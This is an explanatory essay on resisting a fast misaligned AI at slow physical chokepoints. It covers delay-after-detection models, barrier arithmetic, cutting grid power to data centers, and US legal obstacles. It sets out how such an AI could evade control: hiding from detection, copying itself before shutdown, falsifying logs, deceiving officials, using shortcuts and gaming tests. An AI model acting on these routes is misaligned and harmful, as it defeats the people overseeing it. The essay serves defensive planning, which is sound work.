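# Defending against a fast misaligned AI at slow physical chokepoints

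## What it means to defend at a slow physical chokepoint

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. Part of the danger is that it could think, copy itself and act on computers many times faster than people can. Defense at physical chokepoints is a family of proposals for resisting such an AI where speed helps it least, because its next step requires electricity, chips, a physical presence at a particular site or a person's consent. The proposals suit AI from roughly human-level to moderately superhuman. Whether they would have any effect on far stronger systems is disputed.

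### The dilemma

Most of the evidence about speed comes from computer security. CrowdStrike, a security firm, has documented an intruder moving from one machine on a network to the next in 27 seconds. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) concludes that no process that waits for a person to spot, assess and escalate a problem can work in that window. AI systems already run intrusions with little human help. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous network defense, cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. An AI system did 80 to 90 percent of the work against about thirty targets, and its human operators stepped in at only four to six points. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a breach that AI agents had carried out from start to finish, in thousands of actions.

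Keeping a person in the approval chain does little good if the person cannot keep up. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), one condition of meaningful human control is that people can step in "while intervention can still change the outcome". When reviewers inside AI companies have too much to review, they either approve the work with little scrutiny or pass the review to more AI agents, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece on military AI, calls rubber-stamp approval the worst of both options because it slows the defense without making it safer.

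The usual remedy is to let a defensive AI take consequential actions without a person approving each one. Such a system could quarantine machines and revoke accounts within seconds. But people would then have to trust a second AI with real power, just after seeing how badly that can go with the first. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, remarks that an AI designed to hunt down and delete a rogue one would probably need to be just as unconstrained. Testing such an AI beforehand provides only limited assurance. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that a capable system with the wrong goals has a strong incentive to behave well in tests, because good behavior gets it deployed.

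The first half of this dilemma is easy to overstate. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that "machine speed" describes a very small subset of cyberattacks, and that people still tend to run the most damaging ones, wholly or in part. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reads the Hugging Face breach as a sign that defenders need faster tools, but finds no measured advantage for attack or defense and no common measure of their speed. Both points are fair for present-day intrusions, but they are less reassuring about a misaligned AI, which would have no human partner to slow it down.

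The proposal is to resist where the AI depends on slow physical steps. An AI might take over a network in half a minute, but if its next step requires a truckload of chips or a plant manager's signature, people may have hours or months to respond instead of seconds. Gruetzemacher writes that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system". Defenders should instead rely on physical and mathematical limits that the system cannot get around. Defensive AI can still help by reading logs and raising alarms, but it does not have to control the switch that stops the system.

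### Four tests for a chokepoint

A step is a chokepoint if the AI needs it, cannot easily replace it, and cannot easily speed it up, and if people can block it.

1. Need: without the step, the AI's plan fails or shrinks to something tolerable.
2. Substitution: no other supplier, route or method gets the AI the same result soon enough to matter.
3. Hurry: more thinking, more copies of the AI or more money shortens the step only a little.
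4. Human hold: people can block the step, using means that the AI does not control.

One possible chokepoint is the grid electricity that supplies a data center, a building full of computing hardware. The AI needs it because chips do not run without power. But batteries or generators at the site may substitute for the grid after the connection goes dead, and *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* names private generation as a way to bypass controls on the grid. Restoring the connection is hard to speed up if the repair needs a crew and a truck. People control the grid supply only as long as the breaker can be operated by hand as well as by software.

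A slow step helps the defender only if someone is in a position to stop it. Bacteria take days to grow no matter how intelligent the AI that ordered the work is, but nobody can stop the culture if it sits in a laboratory that nobody watches. The defender then has to find a neighboring step that people do control, such as the order for synthetic DNA. Legal delays have a similar limit. A clinical trial takes years partly because the law requires it, and a misaligned AI that doesn't want an approved drug can skip the trial. A rule is a chokepoint only if somebody enforces it at a step the AI has to go through.

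Human consent can also fail as a barrier when the AI can ask someone else. Persuading any one person takes time, but an AI for which any willing helper will do can write to ten thousand people at once. Consent is a much better barrier when the AI needs it from a particular official, or from several people who must all agree.

### Denying an input and gating an act

One of the two ways defenders can use a chokepoint is to deny the AI something it runs on. Cutting the power to a malfunctioning workshop machine stops it, whatever the fault. For an AI, the main inputs of this kind are electricity and chips. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI depends on to survive and operate at global scale: data centers, networks, robots, production, and power generation and distribution.

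The other use is to gate a harmful act. Examples include a bank employee who phones the account holder before releasing a large transfer, a guard who checks a visitor's name against a list, and a shipping clerk who holds a parcel until the paperwork arrives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends both tracking AI chips to control an input and screening DNA orders to gate an act.

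Each lets the defender act without knowing a different thing. Whoever cuts the power doesn't need to know what the AI intends, but must know where it is running, which can be hard to find out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is no red button that turns off AI. Companies could switch off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers. Gruetzemacher adds that a sophisticated adversary may have spread to consumer devices, which the authorities cannot easily target. Denial also affects everyone else who relies on the same hardware or power line.

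The bank employee, by contrast, does not care where the request came from or whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related distinction between containing an AI at its source and stopping it when it tries to do harm. It says a large advantage of the second approach is that it would also work against criminals or rogue states using an obedient AI. But someone has to recognize the act as harmful, and an AI blocked at a guarded chokepoint can look for an unguarded one. The commentary considers nuclear and chemical weapons, food, water, power plants and self-driving cars, and doubts that anyone could put layers of people around all of them.

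### What speed buys

In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human brain. It can read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, it can watch the cup fall toward the carpet for what feels like hours, and meanwhile order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers. The replacement still takes as long as usual to be delivered.

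In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, assumes a milder case, in which millions of copies of an AI take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would still limit them. Writing software, drawing up plans and sending messages all get faster. Cells and animals still grow at their usual rate: culturing bacteria can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people years. Hardware and materials also limit the pace, as does communicating with people. A committee that receives a thousand pages from an AI in a second still has to read them at its own rate. Construction and transport are slow too, since concrete has to set and ships have to cross oceans.

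Even attacks on computers have slow parts. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) adopts earlier scholars' propositions that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. The 27-second figure describes a single move within a campaign.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose a plan takes a human team 100 days, 60 of them spent thinking and writing software and 40 waiting for construction and deliveries. If an AI does the thinking *s* times faster, the total becomes

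total time = 60/*s* + 40 days.

At a speedup of 100, the plan takes 40.6 days. At a speedup of 10,000, it takes 40 days and about nine minutes, so becoming a hundred times faster saves the AI only about half a day. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law, and it is a strong argument for defending at the slow step.

Intelligence can still shorten the 40 days, though. An AI running at 100 times human speed gets about eleven years' worth of thinking out of them, per copy. It can line up a second supplier, rehearse what to tell the inspector, or notice that two deliveries planned one after the other could travel at the same time. Good planning makes each slow step more likely to succeed on the first try and reduces the number of slow steps. Amodei expects that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, even though cells would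 divide no faster, because many discoveries don't depend on one another and can proceed in parallel. He also warns that constraints which look hard in the short run soften later, as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". A defender therefore can't rely on a chokepoint indefinitely. In five years, robots may perform a step that only human technicians can perform now.

### How much the limits protect

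Researchers disagree about how far this can go. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their work at the policy research organization RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellect, would be limited by computation, information theory and physics. Safeguards that rest on those limits, such as secret keys kept offline, might "deny, delay, and expose" an attack and give people time to respond. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect containment. Others hold that only an AI of comparable ability could stop a superintelligence, or that nothing could, which is roughly the conclusion of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An intermediate view, from the forum commentary on hardening, is that the approach is worth trying, but that human attackers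 have already beaten many of the safeguards RAND suggests, and that upgrading the world's defenses could take years, which a rapid rise in AI capability would not allow.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are surely right about the physics, which guarantees that a computer without electricity stops. But the person at the breaker may not find out in time, believe the warning, or refuse a bribe. Some of the disagreement also comes from the two sides picturing different machines. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* grants that a superintelligence could probably keep people from pressing an off-switch, but still calls a kill switch potentially "invaluable" against a lesser AI. The case for chokepoints is considerably stronger for AI between human-level and moderately superhuman than the argument over superintelligence would suggest.

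Carlsmith's report, updated in May 2022, gives the most useful account of that range. It distinguishes seeking power from getting and keeping it, and "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable". An AI's success depends on its own ability and on the opposition it meets, which will include monitoring and defenses that other AI systems have improved. Gaining power gets harder once humans notice the attempt and try to stop it. More computing hardware would let an AI run more copies of itself, but making that hardware takes factories that cost billions of dollars. New technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Automated factories and weapons are easier for an AI to take over than ones that depend on human labor, which it would have to get by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people.

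Even so, Carlsmith's update raised the report's estimate of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Human correction could fail because capabilities rise too quickly for people to learn from early incidents, because cautious developers lose ground to reckless ones, or because nobody sees anything to correct. Carlsmith notes that large projects are hard to hide, since manufacturing and research need noticeable infrastructure. But an AI can build a good deal in the open if the work looks like ordinary business, and one that understands how much it would lose if detected has reason to finish as many of the slow steps as possible while people still think it is on their side.

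## When a slow step gives people enough time

A slow step protects people only if enough of it remains when they notice the attack. If an AI needs two weeks to get hardware delivered and installed, and its defenders find out on the thirteenth day, they have one day to act. The timing condition is

delay left after detection > response time.

The delay is the time the attacker still needs, after the first detection, to get through its remaining barriers and steps. The response time runs from that detection until the blocking action has taken effect, including the time people spend deciding. People have enough time if the delay is longer than the response time, however long the whole attack takes. If the first alarm comes in the last hour of a year-long plan, they have at most an hour to stop it.

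### From nuclear sites to computer networks

The condition comes from the protection of nuclear material against human intruders. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, compares the time an intruder needs to cross areas, break barriers and complete the theft or sabotage with the time the site needs to detect, assess and respond. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. An alarm after that point may help investigators, but the response force will arrive too late to stop the intruder.

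Sample figures from a US military building manual, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), show how this works. An intruder needs 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence, crosses open ground at ten feet per second, and spends 1 to 2 minutes on the building's outer door, 2 to 4 minutes on a hardened inner door and 3 minutes on the work inside. The manual puts the total at 8 minutes 39 seconds. Suppose guards need five minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds when the outer door gives way, they have about six minutes, assuming the inner door takes three. If it sounds only when the inner door gives way, they have three minutes and arrive too late. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, and a better sensor in the inner room would not help. A taller fence without a sensor would not help either, because the guards don't set out until an alarm sounds. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS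 Design* (2025), a course on protecting research reactors, still teaches "delay after detection" as a principle.

The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability of sensing an intrusion by the probability of assessing the alarm correctly. If a sensor catches 90 percent of intrusions and the guard dismisses half of those alarms, the site detects 45 percent. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) combines the chances of detection up to the critical detection point, then multiplies the result by the chance that the guards win once they arrive. It rates the whole site by its weakest path.

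In *Time-based security explained*, the security consultant Winn Schwartau (1998) applied the same reasoning to computer networks. His rule is that the time protection holds (P) must exceed the time to detect an attack (D) plus the time to react (R). In his example of a jewelry store, one hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm takes a second and the police take two minutes, which gives the thieves 121 seconds.

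Nobody can say how long a firewall will hold, so Schwartau advises defenders to set protection time (P) to zero for networks too and ask how much damage an intruder could do before they detect and respond (D + R). For an illustrative company, D + R is 9 minutes 10 seconds. An intruder making one move every 27 seconds, the fastest move that CrowdStrike documented, could make about twenty moves in that time. This pessimism about software seems right against a fast AI, and it is a good reason to put the delay in a delivery or a construction job, where people can estimate P from the schedule.

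The condition can also hold because the block is already in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between consequential changes in AI capability with the time people need to assess and respond to them. It concludes that a slower response does not by itself prove the safeguards inadequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior. For example, if a depot's clerk follows a rule never to release a server rack without a countersigned order, the depot needs no time to respond to a forged order.

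### What a thousandfold speedup saves

Suppose a misaligned AI has to get past five digital barriers, such as passwords and separated networks, each of which would take a skilled human team 2 days. It then needs a rack of chips delivered and installed, a physical step that takes 14 days. (These numbers are invented.) At human speed, the attack takes 24 days. If the AI does the digital part 1,000 times faster, those 10 days shrink to about 14 minutes, but the whole attack still takes 14.01 days, which is only 1.7 times faster.

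This is Amdahl's law again, as in the 100-day plan. For any task in which a share *p* of the original time speeds up by a factor *s*, it gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here *p* is 10/24, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 24/14, or about 1.71, however large *s* is. Amdahl (1967) made the same point about computers without using an equation. In the programs of the time, about 40 percent of the instructions were housekeeping that seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought engineers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even then, the housekeeping alone would limit a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors worked on the rest.

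Greater intelligence can save an AI most of the failed attempts at a slow step, but the successful attempt still takes time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. When the remaining tasks were easy, a superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. With 75 percent noise it was 7.5 times as fast, but mostly because the ordinary agent wasted time on dead ends. The superintelligent agent's own time rose only from 12 steps to 13. Telling physical hypotheses apart usually takes an experiment, which needs apparatus and time to run. Defenders should therefore count the time a step takes when everything goes right. If human teams usually need three tries at a 14-day installation, the delay against a capable AI is 14 days rather than 42.

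Amdahl's law also assumes that the task stays the same, whereas Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around slow steps. Amdahl similarly conceded that computer engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though the bottlenecks left at any moment are the hard ones.

### The chance of going unnoticed

Nobody knows in advance when the first alarm will come, so the timing condition has to be stated as a probability. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, distinguishes two ways of using layers of protection: a blockade, where defenders rely on at least one barrier holding, and a delay strategy, where they expect every barrier to fall and rely on finding the attacker before the last one does. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how well both strategies perform when AI makes attacks faster, more numerous and more varied.

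The delay model needs only a few quantities. Defenders detect an active attacker at a rate λ, each barrier takes the attacker a time τ, and there are *n* barriers. If detection is equally likely at every moment, the attacker passes one barrier unnoticed with probability exp(−λτ), and all of them with probability

exp(−λτn).

If there are *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

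1 − (1 − exp(−λτn))^N.

When barriers take different times, as in the worked example, the total delay replaces τn. Suppose the detection rate is 0.2 per day, so defenders take five days on average to notice an attack in progress. At human speed, the attacker is exposed for 24 days and stays undetected with probability exp(−4.8), or 0.8 percent. If the digital steps are 1,000 times faster, the exposure falls to 14.01 days and the probability rises to 6.1 percent, which is more than seven times as high but still tolerable for many purposes. Without the physical step, the same speedup raises the probability from 13.5 percent to 99.8 percent.

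These figures assume that detection ends the attack immediately. If the response takes 4 days, an alarm in the last 4 days comes too late, so the critical detection point falls about 10 days into the fast attack. Only detection during those 10 days can stop the attack, so the 6.1 percent figure rises to about 13.5 percent.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Human speed | Digital steps 1,000 times faster |
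|---|---|---|
| Five digital barriers only, immediate response | 13.5% | 99.8% |
| Digital barriers and 14-day physical step, immediate response | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Digital barriers and 14-day physical step, 4-day response | 1.8% | 13.5% |

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. One slow step that would stop most single attacks is a poor defense against an AI that can keep trying. Even if people respond immediately, fifty independent attempts, each with a 6.1 percent chance of success, have about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

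Lohn's main finding is that a few more barriers offset an exponential increase in attempts, because each barrier multiplies the attacker's chance of success by the same fraction. If λτ is 1 and defenders want the total risk at 0.1 percent, the formula requires about 21 barriers against a million attempts and about 35 against a trillion. The digital barriers in the worked example are weaker, with λτ at 0.4 each, so offsetting ten times as many attempts at human speed takes about six more of them.

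Physical steps can have the same effect. Adding a second 14-day step that the AI cannot start until the first is finished lowers the chance that one of the fifty fast attempts succeeds from 96 percent to about 17 percent. A third lowers it to about 1 percent. Doubling the detection rate to 0.4 per day helps almost exactly as much as adding the second step, because the formula multiplies rate by delay. This makes a strong case for defensive AI that only watches and raises alarms, since better alarms make an attack much less likely to succeed when it contains a step that the misaligned AI can't hurry.

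### When only the attacker speeds up

The encouraging result depends on λτ staying reasonably large. If attack and defense both become 1,000 times faster, τ shrinks and λ grows by the same factor, so the attacker's chance on a single attempt stays the same, although the attacker can make more attempts per month. If only the attacker speeds up, λτ for a digital barrier falls from 0.4 to 0.0004. An extra barrier then multiplies the attacker's chance by 0.9996, so it gives almost no protection.

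Lohn argues in an earlier paper that defenders can be slower than attackers if they have enough barriers. In a version of the model where broken barriers stay visible, defenders need more barriers than the attacker can break in the time it takes to discover and repair a breach. If defenders take five days to notice a breach and four to respond, and the attacker takes two days to break each barrier, five barriers are enough. Against an attacker 1,000 times faster, defenders would need more than 4,500, which is too many for any organization to work behind.

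*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar warning. It models the unpatched flaws in a piece of software as a queue that defenders and attackers race to clear. In its illustrative baseline, attackers exploit 2.06 flaws per unit of time. When AI makes flaw discovery, attacks and patching all four times faster, that rate also rises fourfold, to 8.24. If patching stays at its old speed, the rate rises to 13.23, more than six times the baseline. Matching the attackers' speed therefore limits the increase in successful attacks but does not prevent it.

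It is uncertain whether AI will speed up attackers more than defenders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but its effect on their frequency is unknown. The report suggests attackers may gain more because AI tools lack standard quality checks, which makes the tools hard to adopt in critical sectors but doesn't hold attackers back. However, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recounts Hugging Face's report that AI-assisted analysis cut the time needed to reconstruct its 2026 breach from days to hours. Lohn observes that some digital steps are already close to as fast as they can go. Software scans networks automatically, stolen files travel at the speed of the connection, and phishing has to wait for someone to open the message. Assuming a thousandfold speedup is probably too pessimistic for steps like these.

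### Where the assumptions give way

The constant detection rate is the most doubtful assumption. Lohn adopts it for lack of a reason to think an attacker becomes more or less visible over time, but a physical step can change how visible the attacker is. Breaking into five systems sets off alarms, while waiting for a delivery may produce no signs of an attack. If detection drops to 0.05 per day during the 14-day step, the fast attack goes unnoticed about 50 percent of the time instead of 6.1 percent. The physical delay therefore helps defenders little unless somebody is watching the supplier, the loading dock or the power meter.

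Uncertainty about the rate raises the attacker's chance of success even when the average is right. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 per day throughout the attack. The average is still 0.2, but the attacker's chance is about 25 percent, because nearly all of the risk comes from the lower rate. Variation in response times also raises the risk. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,400 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects and found that very long patching delays were far more common than a constant-rate model predicts. In the worked example, nine responses of 2 days and one of 22 days also average 4 days, but the attacker's chance is 18 percent instead of 13.5, since a 22-day response always comes too late to stop a 14-day step.

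Lohn's formula assumes that attackers can erase every trace of the barriers behind them, so defenders can catch them only at the current one. It doesn't account for attackers hiding what they are doing now. Lohn points out that human attackers often move slowly on purpose to stay below the threshold for an alert, and an AI could do the same. If it spends three times as long on a barrier but is only a tenth as noticeable, λτ falls from 0.4 to 0.12 and the AI is less likely to be caught. If its order for chips looks like every other order, λ is close to zero and a 14-month wait protects hardly any better than a 14-day one. Sandia National Laboratories regards insiders as especially formidable because their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass parts of the protection. An AI that a company already uses may start with all three.

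The 96 percent chance that at least one of fifty AI copies succeeds assumes that their attempts are independent and that defenders treat each discovery as an isolated incident. Worms and networks of hijacked computers make huge numbers of attempts today, but these tend to succeed or fail together because they repeat the same trick. If all fifty copies follow one plan with one weakness, their joint chance could be much closer to a single copy's 6.1 percent than to 96 percent. Running the copies at the same time also makes early discovery more likely. At 0.2 detections per day for each copy, defenders should catch the first one in about two and a half hours, and if they then halt every similar delivery, the other forty-nine fail as well.

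But copies can also help one another. Lohn models attackers who learn, so a barrier stays open to an attacker who has beaten it. Even then, 15 barriers hold the risk from 100,000 separate attackers below 5 percent if each barrier takes about 20 attempts and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection. Lohn assumes, however, that each attacker must break the barriers anew, since people who share their discoveries widely risk tipping off the defenders. Copies of one AI could share everything they learn over a private channel. Barriers can also share a weakness. If one stolen administrator password opens three of the five, the defender effectively has three barriers. Barriers of different kinds, such as a password and a padlock, are less likely to fall to the same trick.

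The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot get around the step. Rodriguez (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, teaches analysts at nuclear sites to draw every layer between the fence and the target, along with every door, duct and wall in each layer. A typical site has hundreds of paths, and an intruder can take each one by force, stealth or deceit. Sometimes the drawing shows a "jump". For example, if the target's enclosure shares a wall with the outer part of the building, an intruder can break through that wall and skip the controlled room in between.

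For the AI in the worked example, a shortcut around the slow delivery might be a rack of chips that is already installed and that a careless owner rents out online. With that shortcut, the AI's chance of success would be 99.8 percent. If defenders think there is even a one in ten chance that such a shortcut exists, the overall risk is about 15 percent, and the shortcut accounts for most of it. They would do better to spend their next month looking for shortcuts than lengthening the delivery.

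### Delays imposed by choice

Lohn counts defenders' ability to add delays deliberately as an advantage, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts. If each of the five digital barriers in the worked example imposes a one-day wait that no amount of computing can shorten, the fast attack takes 19 days and its chance of success falls from 6.1 percent to 2.2 percent. Without the physical step, the same waits lower the chance from 99.8 percent to 37 percent.

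A transfer limit makes large files slow to copy. One terabyte leaves a network in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. If the outgoing link carries only a megabyte per second, the copy takes eleven and a half days, however fast the AI thinks. The limit has to apply to the link as a whole, or an AI will split the file among many accounts. A lock-out slows guessing in a similar way. If the system locks for an hour after every ten tries, an attacker gets 240 tries a day and would need 11 years to go through every six-digit code.

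These measures also burden ordinary users. A researcher with a good reason to move that terabyte also waits eleven and a half days. An attacker can lock out the staff by entering wrong codes for everyone's account. Reviewing 500 approval requests a day at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, or the full-time work of five people, and a persuasive AI may still convince one of them. Lohn cites slower systems, annoyed users and added expense as reasons organizations may struggle to add many layers.

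A slow step can also weaken security. In Yun and colleagues' model, defenders whose patching capacity just keeps pace with new flaws suffer 6.79 breaches per unit of time, while defenders with twice that capacity suffer 0.29. An approval queue that takes time from the patching team could therefore let in more attackers than it delays.

Long waits are easiest to justify for consequential acts that most employees don't perform in a typical week, such as copying an AI model's files out of the building, buying servers or giving someone administrator rights. Urgent repairs need a quicker route, but an AI will try to pass its own request off as urgent, so someone has to check the claim by means that the AI doesn't control. The wait itself also has to be outside the AI's control. If the timer is software on a network that the AI administers, the AI can edit it and end the delay. A delay is harder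 for the AI to shorten if it depends on a separate device with a slow cable or a key in another person's drawer.

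## Cutting the electricity to data centers

A computer stops within a fraction of a second of losing power. But to cut power to a misaligned AI, people have to find the building where it runs, get the authority to act, and open the breakers that connect the building to the grid. Then they have to keep fuel trucks away while the building's batteries and generators run down, and make sure nobody turns the machines back on. In this case the slowness hurts the defenders, because each step adds to their response time.

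### From the breaker to the empty tank

A data center that draws 30 megawatts (MW) uses about as much power as 25,000 American homes. Its utility can usually cut its power in seconds by opening the breakers remotely, or send a crew to open them by hand in about an hour. The servers keep running because batteries take over at once and typically last 5 to 15 minutes, which gives the diesel generators ample time to start. Most large sites store enough fuel for one to three days, commonly 48 hours.

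At full load, the generators burn about 100,000 gallons of diesel in 48 hours. Replacing it takes about six tanker trucks a day, which police can turn away at the gate. This makes fuel delivery a chokepoint, because the AI can't get diesel past a closed road by thinking faster. But an AI that controls the building's software can make the fuel last longer by shutting down other users' computers. At a quarter of the load, with three of every four generators off, a 48-hour supply lasts eight days.

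The AI's files are still on the drives after the generators run out of fuel, and many servers start by themselves when power returns. Someone therefore has to padlock the breakers open until a crew has unplugged the network cables and removed or wiped the drives. A breaker that software can close is a poor safeguard if other copies of the AI might get into the utility's network.

Suppose officials need three days to find the data center, two days to get a court order and an hour to open the breakers. If the backup generators have 48 hours of diesel, the AI stops a little over seven days after the first alarm. If the operator cooperates, officials don't need a court order or have to wait for the fuel to run out. Staff can disconnect the servers from the grid, the batteries and the generators, which stops the AI about three days after the alarm instead of seven.

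Seven days is short enough to interrupt a 14-day delivery of chips if the alarm comes in the first week, but far too long to stop the AI from copying itself. If its files take up a terabyte, as in the earlier transfer example, then during the 48 hours on diesel it could send about 170 copies over the fast link but only about a sixth of a copy over the throttled link. Whoever cuts the power should therefore cut or throttle the network first, because otherwise the AI will have two more days to copy itself elsewhere while the generators run.

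### Finding the building

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists inability to physically locate the AI as one of five ways an order to cut the power could fail. The paper focuses mainly on inference, the running of a trained model, because an AI that has escaped control has already finished its training. Inference needs far less computing hardware than training, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

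A large training run is hard to hide. Tens of thousands of chips or more have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into enormous buildings that need their own substations. Neighbors and the local utility know the location of one such site, Colossus, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models. At full power, Colossus would use as much electricity as 200,000 American homes, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

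By contrast, a single rack of 72 modern AI chips, which can run at least one copy of a very large model, draws roughly 120 kilowatts. Ten racks would draw 1.2 MW, or 4 percent of the 30 MW building's load. The utility's meter at the substation measures the whole building and can't show how much each tenant uses. Copies of an AI also don't need the constant, rapid contact with each other that training requires, so the ten racks could be in ten different cities. To find them, investigators would have to follow network traffic and payments, and the AI may have rented its racks through a company with an innocuous name.

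Even if investigators find the racks, opening the breaker also cuts power to the other 96 percent of the building, which might store a hospital's records or process a bank's payments.

### The last rung of the ladder

Colgan and colleagues put a power cut last on a "ladder" of six responses to an AI that has escaped control, because it is the most damaging and least precise. Each response is included because the earlier ones may fail.

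| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the AI | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking the AI's credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds accounts or credentials that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware that the developer doesn't control |
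| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, the operator of the building | Officials have to reach many private firms, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses hardware outside the United States |

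The first two rungs already look unreliable. The paper notes signs that AI agents in testing may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

Officials would consider the sixth rung only after the others had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures could happen together because a capable AI would try to cause them all, by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown, or by sending them false monitoring data.

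The paper describes a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. It avoids relying on a threat to civilization because people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in that case. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a shared data center. The license gives the developer no control over the adapted AI or its hardware, so the third rung fails. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access, and the second rung fails too. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Meanwhile, it gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring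 shows nothing wrong.

Cutting the power could help here, because the AI depends on particular racks in a known building and most of the hospitals it has broken into probably don't own hardware that could run it. But if even one of those few hundred organizations has suitable servers, the AI could move there before a judge has read the petition. The paper says in a footnote that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue the order, and that some agents already seem able to transfer to almost any device. A power cut is much more likely to stop an AI that needs ten racks of scarce chips than one that fits on a laptop.

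### What the law allows

The main finding of Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) is that, under current law, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly cut the power to stop an escaped AI. Grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and they weren't written for a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away without human direction. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

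Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the courts are still the realistic route, and that disconnection from the grid is "at best a weak backstop". US judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when a danger is urgent enough, but preparing the case may well take longer than the ruling, because officials need a legal claim, a defendant and evidence. In the paper's example, the defendant sincerely believes that nothing is wrong.

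The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but Congress designed them to keep the power on. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) discusses Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections and require companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a war or in "emergency" conditions. The section does not mention disconnecting a customer because of what the customer's computers are doing. In May 2025 the department used it to stop a Michigan utility from retiring its J.H. Campbell coal plant, although state and federal regulators had determined that the grid didn't need the plant. An administration willing to read "emergency" that broadly might also try to stretch the law to cover a dangerous AI. A utility might obey such an order before the courts decided whether it was legal, but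 defenders can't count on that.

The department has also used this power on data centers. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized grid operators to have data centers and other large sites run on their backup generators, which freed electricity for everyone else. Such an order is meant to keep both the grid and the data centers running. It shows that officials can arrange a disconnection quickly, but the backup generators it relies on would also keep a data center running if officials were trying to shut it down.

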